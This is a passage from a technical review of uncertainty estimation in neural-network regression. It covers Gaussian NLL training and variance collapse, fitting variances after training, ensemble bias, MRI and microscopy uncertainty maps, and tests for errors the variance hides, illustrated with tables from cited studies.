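| Yacht | 0.0226 (2.37) | 0.657 (−0.77) | 0.0226 (2.29) | 0.0226 (1.86) | 0.0226 (1.33) |

Training with the ordinary NLL made the error more than 20 times larger on the naval and yacht data. Stirn and colleagues' method avoided this, but on six of the eleven data sets its variances scored worse than a constant variance would have. The variances were fitted to training errors, so some had probably collapsed. Multiplying them all by a single factor fitted on held-out points might correct much of the problem.

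On the small molecules that Jordahn and colleagues used, this method still had a worse NLL than a constant variance on six of ten properties, even after rescaling. For the internal energy at absolute zero, its NLL was −2.32, against −2.85 for the constant variance. It also ranked the molecules poorly, as those with the smallest variances had larger errors than the rest.

Jordahn and colleagues suggest a reason. Suppose the mean depends only on one input and the noise only on another. A network that learns from the mean alone can discard the second input in its early layers, so a variance output at the end can't use that input to predict the noise. *CAAL* (2026), on atmospheric data, describes the same compromise, in which blocking the variance gradients steadies the mean but limits what the shared layers learn about the noise.

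### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues' own method, which fits linear variance outputs to a frozen network on held-out points, also leaves the mean unchanged. Reading the earlier layers was important. For the same internal energy, a variance output on the last layer had an NLL of −0.84, with very large differences between runs, while one on an earlier layer had an NLL of −3.37.

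The last layer sometimes still contained the information. A small nonlinear network attached to it fully closed the gap on ten of thirteen targets, but only with a well-chosen weight decay.

The main drawback is that the mean cannot learn from the held-out points. A small number may be enough, though. For one internal energy, 200 held-out molecules already gave a better NLL than networks that learned the mean and variance together. The method also works on networks that are impractical to retrain. For one trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out molecules lowered the NLL to −1.36, compared with 0.29 for a constant variance, without changing any prediction.

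Fitting the variance after the mean gives up any accuracy that the mean might gain from training them together. On Californian house prices, training with the ordinary NLL gave an average absolute error of 0.291, against 0.308 with squared error. The NLL also gave a 5% lower error for the energy of the highest occupied orbital, but a 4% higher error for the internal energy. Fitting the variance afterwards may also make it less informative. For the internal energy, it was worse at distinguishing molecules from an unfamiliar data set, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 against 0.91 for joint training.

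These differences in accuracy are surprisingly small after the twentyfold losses in the earlier experiments. Jordahn and colleagues trained every network until its mean stopped improving, and they suspect that other groups stopped at the best validation NLL. Stopping there can end training too early, because the validation NLL gets worse once the variances begin to collapse, even if the mean is still improving. Early stopping cannot explain the result on the sine curve, where 10 million updates were not enough.

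Fitting the variance afterwards looks especially attractive for a stored volume, because the errors at all the points are available and nothing has to be held out. A linear output on a layer of 64 neurons also adds only 65 numbers to the file.

### Changing the strength of a penalty

Li and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy directly on four stored volumes, using networks of about equal size. Their own method uses 256 bins and minimises the cross-entropy (a loss that falls as the probability on the correct bin rises) plus λ times the squared error. AUSE is in millionths of the data range.

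| Volume | PSNR, squared error | PSNR, Gaussian NLL | Bins, λ = 0: PSNR (AUSE) | Bins, λ = 50: PSNR (AUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mixing | 32.35 | 31.03 | 31.45 (2,210) | 32.49 (2,290) |
| Magnetic reconnection | 43.79 | 41.65 | 42.90 (246) | 42.88 (245) |
| Bonsai scan | 36.35 | 30.86 | 35.91 (261) | 36.03 (948) |
| Aneurysm scan | 37.08 | 31.76 | 36.17 (3.4) | 36.89 (5.1) |

Reconstruction accuracy was lower with the Gaussian NLL than with a squared-error loss, by 1.3 and 2.1 dB on the simulations and by more than 5 dB on the scans, where the mean squared error was about 3.5 times larger. On the aneurysm scan, the Gaussian NLL lost thin vessels that the squared-error loss preserved.

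Weighting errors by inverse variance is a more likely cause of the lower reconstruction accuracy than the Gaussian assumption, which Li and colleagues blame, because squared error also assumes a Gaussian, with constant variance. Most of an aneurysm scan is empty space, where errors and variances can become tiny, so those points would dominate training and the vessels would have little influence. A run with β-NLL or a warm-up would test this, but the paper includes neither.

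They varied λ on two other volumes. As λ rose from zero, PSNR improved and AUSE stayed the same until λ passed about 100, when AUSE began to get worse. They chose 50 as a cautious setting for all their volumes, but it may not be safe on every volume. On the bonsai scan, λ = 50 raised PSNR by only 0.12 dB and more than tripled AUSE, to 948. Squared error alone, with the same bins, had an AUSE of 265 on that scan, so the 948 may come from one bad run.

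Here a larger λ puts less emphasis on the variance, whereas in the multi-decoder ensemble a larger weight put more emphasis on it. In that ensemble, the predictions again became less accurate only beyond a threshold.

Some penalties appear to improve both the reliability of the variance and the accuracy of the reconstruction. Vats, Farup and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Regularization for Image-to-Image Translation*, trained networks to turn ordinary endoscopy images into colour-enhanced ones. For each pixel, each network predicts the scale of the error distribution and its shape (how heavy its tails are). The penalty sums the differences in shape between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that neighbours usually have similar errors.

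With the penalty, PSNR rose from 28.7 to 29.3 dB on one data set and from 35.4 to 38.3 dB on another. On images with added noise, PSNR rose with the penalty in four of six tests and fell in two. The researchers tried penalty strengths of 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. The strongest made the shape nearly the same at every pixel, which removes the differences a user needs.

The reported improvements used a penalty weight of 10⁻¹², far smaller than the likelihood term's weight of 10⁻⁴. Even if the code averages the likelihood term over the 240,100 pixels and sums the penalty, as the formula suggests, the penalty has about 400 times less weight per pixel. It is hard to see how so weak a penalty could produce a 3 dB improvement, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would rule out chance. Vats and colleagues judged the uncertainty maps only by eye, so we don't know whether the penalty made the maps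 match the errors better.

### Judging the trade-off

A rising correlation between uncertainty and absolute error is not enough to justify a penalty, because less accurate mean predictions can also raise it. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the points and 2 for the other half, and the stated uncertainties are exactly right. The correlation is then 0.39. If the standard deviation in the harder half grows to 6 and the stated uncertainties increase to match, the correlation rises to 0.61, while PSNR falls by 8.7 dB. A user who discards the harder half is left with the same errors as before, so the higher correlation doesn't help them.

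Chance variation between training runs can be as misleading as a bad mean. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each method 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, with a new random training set every time. They scored the predicted distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a distribution lies from the true value. For single networks with a variance output, the score varied greatly between runs at some intermediate sizes. At the worst size on Seoul bicycle-rental data, a single run's score typically differed from the 50-run average by 94%, and only 6% of runs scored within 10% of that average. On robot-arm data, the typical difference at the worst size was 40%.

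Reducing the standard error of the average to 10% would take about 16 runs on the robot-arm data and 88 on the bicycle data. β-NLL greatly reduced the instability, which therefore seems to come partly from the ordinary NLL.

A comparison that guards against both problems could go as follows:

1. Train two baselines on squared error. One is the same network without the variance output, and the other is a network enlarged to the full size of the model with a variance. The gap between them is the accuracy that the variance's storage could have bought.
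2. Train the model with the penalty at zero and at several strengths, each about three times the last, until accuracy clearly falls. Include the first baseline with a variance fitted afterwards.
3. Use at least five random starts for every setting, and more where the results vary widely. Stop each run by the error of the mean, then rescale the variances.
4. Record PSNR, the rank correlation with its simulated reference, and ZMS within groups. Also record the typical error among the half of the points with the smallest variances, in the units of the data.
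5. Plot PSNR against the rank correlation, and in a separate plot against the average distance of the group ZMS values from 1. Show the spread between runs as well as the average.
6. Drop any setting that another setting beats on one of these measures and at least equals on the others. Treat differences smaller than the spread between runs as ties.
7. Choose among the remaining settings by what the user needs, and confirm the choice on test data.

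If the correlation rose only because the mean got worse, the typical error in step 4 will show it. A more direct check is to correlate each setting's variances with the errors of the squared-error baseline. If a penalty has made the variance better at predicting where an accurate model fails, this correlation should rise too.

### When the cost is unavoidable

Some reconstruction accuracy can still be lost even when training works perfectly, because a small network cannot fit everything and the loss determines how its capacity is divided. Suppose a volume has a calm half and a turbulent half, and a network has 11 units of capacity to divide between them. With k units, the mean squared error is 1/k² in the calm half and 1,000/k² in the turbulent half. The table gives the best division for squared error, the best division for the NLL, and the division at which β-NLL settles. The last column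 gives the correlation between exactly correct uncertainties and the errors, assuming Gaussian errors.

| Loss | Units, calm and turbulent | Squared error, calm and turbulent | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 0.52 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1.7 and 9.3 | 0.36 and 11.5 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian NLL | 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.033 and 33 | 16.5 | 0.67 |

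Minimising the NLL divides the capacity equally, because halving a tiny error lowers the NLL as much as halving a large one. This reduces reconstruction accuracy by 4.8 dB, and a better optimiser would not recover it, because equal division gives the lowest NLL. With β = 0.5, the reduction is only 0.3 dB. The correlation rises down the table even though the uncertainties are correct in every row.

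Real networks do not divide their capacity so neatly, but the example suggests two tests. If a warm-up, a different β or a variance fitted afterwards restores the accuracy in a network of the same size, the loss caused the problem. If a larger network restores it with the same loss, capacity was probably the limit, although a larger network can also be easier to train.

The training loss seems to explain the poor fits on the sine curve and the naval data, since networks of the same size fitted both well with squared error. If the mean is trained on squared error and then frozen, training the variance cannot make it less accurate. Capacity still limits the variance, which can use only the features that the network kept and whatever storage remains.

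The values in a stored volume contain no measurement noise for the network to discount, so weighting by 1/σ² has no statistical benefit and only changes which regions the network fits best. Unless a user wants extra precision in the calm regions, the mean should be trained on squared error. Predicting the variance should then reduce accuracy by no more than the mean would have gained from the few extra weights that the variance uses.

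## Errors that the variance does not show

Training the mean on squared error and then freezing it protects its accuracy, but the variance can still be small where the mean is badly wrong. A standard formula splits the expected squared error at a point into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr]=\sigma^2(x)+\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]+\bigl(h(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)^2$$

Here h(x) is the true value, y is a measurement of it with noise variance σ²(x), and f(x) is the prediction of a network trained from a random start. The expectations are over the noise and the random starts. The last term is the squared bias, which would remain however many such networks were averaged.

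The spread of an ensemble estimates only the part of the error that comes from variance between trained networks. Suppose five networks predict 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1 at a point where the true value is 12. Their average is off by 2, but their standard deviation is only 0.07, so the squared error is 800 times the variance. The spread would be the same if the true value were 10. Adding networks wouldn't help, because averaging M networks divides the variance part of the error by M and leaves the bias unchanged.

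Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, write each ensemble member's error as a shared part plus an individual part. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels the shared part, so the spread doesn't contain it. Members can share a mistake because they are all too small to fit the function, as happened in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, or because they all learned from the same unrepresentative data. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), on fitting imperfect simulators to data, adds that a shared flaw can cause some disagreement if the models respond to it differently. That disagreement still doesn't measure the shared error.

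A variance output can include the bias, because the Gaussian NLL rewards a variance equal to the squared error, whatever caused it. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, give an exact identity for ensembles whose members have variance outputs:

$$\text{total variance}-e^2=\Bigl(\text{noise variance}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m^2\Bigr)+2\times\text{model variance}$$

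Here e is the error of the average prediction and eₘ is the error of member m. In the example, the members' squared errors average 4.004 and the model variance is 0.004 (dividing by five). If each variance output matched its own member's squared error, the total variance would be 4.004 + 0.004 = 4.008, close to the average prediction's squared error of 4. But the variance outputs can learn this only from points where the error is known.

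### Predicting the error with a second model

Hu, Pezzotti and Welling (2020) concluded early on, in *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction*, that the sum of noise variance and model variance cannot correlate highly with squared error when the bias is large. This claim is too strong, because the bias can be large and still rise and fall with the variance. If the squared bias were nine times the variance at every point, the variance would be a tenth of the expected squared error but would still rank the points perfectly by that error.

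One proposed method trains one network to predict the image and another to predict the size of the first network's errors. The second network can learn the size of the bias without learning its sign. If it could also learn the sign, adding its output to the prediction would remove the error.

Hu and colleagues tested this on knee scans rebuilt from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. They first rescaled the uncertainties of the dropout network and the ensemble on validation data. The gap in the table is the average difference between the predicted and the actual absolute error, in millionths.

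| Method | PSNR, quarter | Gap, quarter | PSNR, eighth | Gap, eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, rate 0.05 | 38.5 | 1.98 | 35.5 | 2.74 |
| Ensemble of five, with variance outputs | 38.0 | 1.98 | 34.4 | 3.01 |
| One network and an error network | 38.9 | 1.77 | 35.6 | 2.54 |
| Five networks and an error network | 39.1 | 1.74 | 36.0 | 2.44 |

The second network predicted errors better, but more accurate images also shrink the gap between predicted and actual error. With a quarter of the measurements, the ensemble's gap was 14% larger than the best method's, and its typical error was about 9% larger. The ensemble's images were probably worse because its members had to use one of the network's image outputs for the variance. More accurate images explain less than half of the advantage over dropout.

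Later work gave mixed support for training a model to predict the error. In the MRI study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, predicting the absolute error directly worked less well than predicting intervals. But the second model of Ho and colleagues ranked errors much better than the original uncertainties did. A second model is worth trying, but it learns only from the errors in its training data, and Hu and colleagues limit their claims to new data of the same kind.

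### When many images fit the same measurements

*Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (Eldaly, Figini and Alexander, 2026) compared ensembles with Bayesian compressed sensing, which needs no training data. Bayesian compressed sensing assumes that an image is simple in some way, such as consisting mostly of flat areas with sharp edges. It then draws thousands of images that fit both this assumption and the measurements, and uses their standard deviation at each pixel as the uncertainty.

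The ensembles used two reconstruction networks, MoDL and VarNet. The table gives the average correlation between uncertainty and error on brain images for different fractions of the full set of measurements.

| Share measured | Bayesian, flat areas | Bayesian, wavelets | MoDL ensemble | VarNet ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

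The Bayesian correlations were typically two to three times as high, but the uncertainty method was not the only difference. The images were also reconstructed by different methods with different prior assumptions, and only the networks learned from example scans. Each uncertainty map therefore had different errors to predict, and the highest correlation a correct map could reach may also have differed. Eldaly and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy or the number of ensemble members.

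A small ensemble would explain some of the gap. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) finds that having too few members weakens the measured relation between spread and error, even when the ensemble is perfectly reliable. In the earlier Gaussian example, using only five members cut the correlation by about a fifth. A cut of that size would lower 0.75 to about 0.6, which is still well above 0.40.

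The ensembles also had no variance output, which probably matters more. When several images fit the same measurements, each member trained on squared error should predict nearly the same average of those images. The spread between members is then small, even though the true image could be any of those images. In the three-part formula, this ambiguity is part of the noise variance, and an ensemble with variance outputs might have captured it.

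The Bayesian method had another advantage, because the researchers simulated the brain measurements with the same formula that the method uses to reconstruct them. With real scanner data, any mistake in that formula would bias the reconstruction, and the method's spread would not include that bias. A fairer test would give every method the same reconstruction and compare how well their uncertainty maps match its errors.

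### When one correction is not enough

In *BEACON* (2026), Ray and Jug trained a network that generates many plausible restorations of a blurred or noisy microscope image. They drew 50 restorations of each image and used their standard deviation as the uncertainty. They plotted typical error against typical uncertainty in 50 bins, as Rasmussen and colleagues did, and tested a straight-line correction fitted on validation images.

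The plots differed between data sets. On two sets of organoid images, the uncertainties were too small, especially the largest ones. The correction helped over much of the range but not in the most uncertain bins. On images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes in cells, the uncertainties were too small in the middle of the range and too large at the top. A straight-line correction can't fix that pattern, and large deviations remained. On images of microtubules, the uncertainties were about right except at the top, where they were too large. The correction overshot there and made smaller uncertainties too large.

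Some of the remaining deviations may come from having so few images. Ray and Jug had two validation images and three test images for each organoid set, and five and ten for the other two sets. The images contain millions of pixels, but these are far from independent. A flexible curve might fit better than a straight line, but with two images it could easily overfit. A factor from one data set is not safe to use on another.

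### Outside the training range

Flow simulations often use a formula, called a turbulence closure, to account for eddies they cannot compute directly. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained small networks to reproduce such a formula, with two inputs and three outputs. The data had no noise, and the researchers could calculate the true value for any input.

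They compared dropout, variational inference, an ensemble of 40 networks and a Gaussian process, which is a non-neural method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. They trained each method once on the whole range of inputs and once on each side of a boundary where the formula changes form, and always tested on 490,000 points that covered both sides. The last two columns give the miscalibration area.

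| Method | Error, trained on whole range | Error, trained on side 1 | Error, trained on side 2 | Miscalibration, side 1 | Miscalibration, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.0005 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Dropout | 0.0008 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Variational inference | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

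The ensemble's error was 80 to 90 times larger when its training data covered only one side. Its spread also grew outside the training range, but not enough to match the error. The paper defines spread as a standard deviation, but the average spreads it reports cannot be standard deviations, because they would imply a far worse NLL than it reports. If they are variances, the ensemble's typical standard deviation was at most about half of its typical error.

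For the networks trained on side 2, most methods also got the pattern of uncertainty wrong. Their uncertainty increased with distance from the training data, but the largest errors were at a point closer to the data. The ensemble followed the errors better, but its spread was too small at the edge of the training range. Grogan and colleagues judged these patterns by eye and did not report correlations.

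The dropout result is weak evidence about dropout in general. The paper gives the dropout rate as 0.1%, in networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. At that rate, about 96% of the passes would use the full network and give identical predictions.

Gallant and Wilson found a similar shortfall in river forecasts. They trained ten networks on daily flows from 1980 to 2005 in 269 Canadian catchments and tested them on 2013 to 2022. After correcting for ensemble size, they divided the standard deviation of the errors by the typical spread. This ratio was 2.1 for the lowest tenth of predicted flows and 4.3 for the highest tenth. It was 18 on the 603 days when the flow exceeded the river's highest flow in the training data.

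The figure of 18 probably overstates the problem. Choosing days by their observed flow favours days that the model underpredicted, which is why Gallant and Wilson also grouped the days by predicted flow. Measurements of extreme flows are also less reliable, and the spread of networks trained on squared error doesn't include measurement noise. But the increase from 2.1 to 4.3 doesn't depend on choosing days by their outcome. Across most of the range, error rose about twentyfold as spread rose tenfold, so a single scale factor cannot correct both ordinary and high flows.

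### Why training errors are a poor guide

Most of the variance penalties described earlier learn from errors on the training data. Those errors are too small, and they can even have the wrong pattern. Linear regression shows both problems exactly. Each training point has a leverage between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the fitted line depends on that point. If the model is correct and the noise variance is 1, the expected squared errors are as follows:

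| Leverage | Error on the training point | Error on a new measurement at the same input | Error when the point is left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

A point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, so its training error is small. This also makes the fit depend on that point's noise, which increases the error on a new measurement. A variance that matched the training errors would rank these three inputs in the reverse order of their errors on new measurements. A penalty that rewards correlation with training errors would favour the same wrong ranking, at least in a model flexible enough to have many high-leverage points.

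Tolloso and colleagues found noise variances that were too small in networks that predict the energies of molecules. They trained ensembles of ten mean-variance networks on 5,000 accurate energies, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 50,000 energies that took less computation. As the pretrained networks trained on the accurate energies, their noise variances shrank with the training errors. After 100 passes through the data, the noise variances were still large enough for the training points. But the squared errors averaged about 80 times the noise variance for unfamiliar molecules and about 200 times for higher-energy shapes of familiar molecules, so the corresponding standard deviations were about 9 and 14 times too small.

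Stopping training at the best validation NLL avoided most of this collapse. The pretrained networks reached that point after only one to three passes. At the higher energies, the chosen networks' calibration error was still about four times larger than at familiar energies without pretraining, and seven times larger with it. However, their variances ranked the errors better than before, probably because the errors differed more in size. Isotonic regression fitted on familiar energies did not correct the calibration.

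Errors measured on points left out of training do not show the reversed order in the table. One way to get them for every point is to split the data into five parts, train on four, record the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. A variance output or a penalty can then use these errors. They slightly overestimate the errors of a final network trained on all the data, but a scale factor can correct much of that. This procedure is unnecessary for a stored volume.

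### Tests for hidden errors

Points held out at random from the same patients, rivers or molecules as the training data share many of its peculiarities, so it is safer to hold out whole patients, rivers or molecules, both for testing and for fitting the scale factor.

A shifted test set shows how a model behaves outside its training conditions. The evaluator picks a property that may change in use, such as energy or flow, trains the model on one end of its range and tests it on the other. Tolloso and colleagues trained on the lower half of each molecule's energies, tested on the top 45% and discarded the band between. They found that moving to unfamiliar molecules barely changed the calibration, while moving to higher energies made it several times worse, so a model that passes one such test may still fail under a different shift.

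An evaluation should report the correlation between uncertainty and error within each group as well as for the pooled data, because the two can have opposite signs. For example, one group might have stated uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 3, 2 and 1, while another has uncertainties of 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 13, 12 and 11. The pooled rank correlation is 0.54, although the order is completely reversed within each group. The variance identifies the group with larger errors but would mislead anyone using it to choose points within that group. If the groups are the familiar and the shifted data, a good pooled score may mean only that the variance is larger on the shifted data.

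Pooling can also hide errors in the size of the predicted variance. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) constructs weather-like ensembles in which two faults cancel, so that the average spread matches the average error. Standard checks indicated perfect reliability, even though the true state was consistently among the most extreme members whenever the average forecast was far from normal. Computing ZMS separately for ordinary and unusual predictions is a simple way to look for such errors.

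It is also worth asking whether a much simpler quantity would rank the errors equally well. For the river forecasts, Gallant and Wilson compared the spread with the predicted flow itself. Their sparsification curves imply these shares of the total squared error:

| The 10% of days with the largest | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|
| Actual errors | 98% |
| Ensemble spread | 92% |
| Predicted flow | 89% |

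Most of the spread's 92% comes from errors being larger when rivers are high, so a forecaster could get nearly the same ranking from a single network. The spread had a clearer advantage among days in the highest tenth of observed flows. Removing the half of those days with the largest spread cut the typical error to 28% of its original value, compared with 35% when removing the half with the highest predicted flow.

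The right simple quantity depends on the task. It might be signal strength for images, as in the study of the solar corona, or distance to the nearest training examples for molecules. Computing its rank correlation and AUSE on the same test points as the variance lets the two be compared, and a partial correlation then shows whether the variance adds any information about the error. If it doesn't, fitting the typical error as a function of the simple quantity on held-out data takes less compute than training an ensemble. That fit also needs to be tested on shifted data, because in the turbulence study distance from the data would have misidentified where the errors were large.
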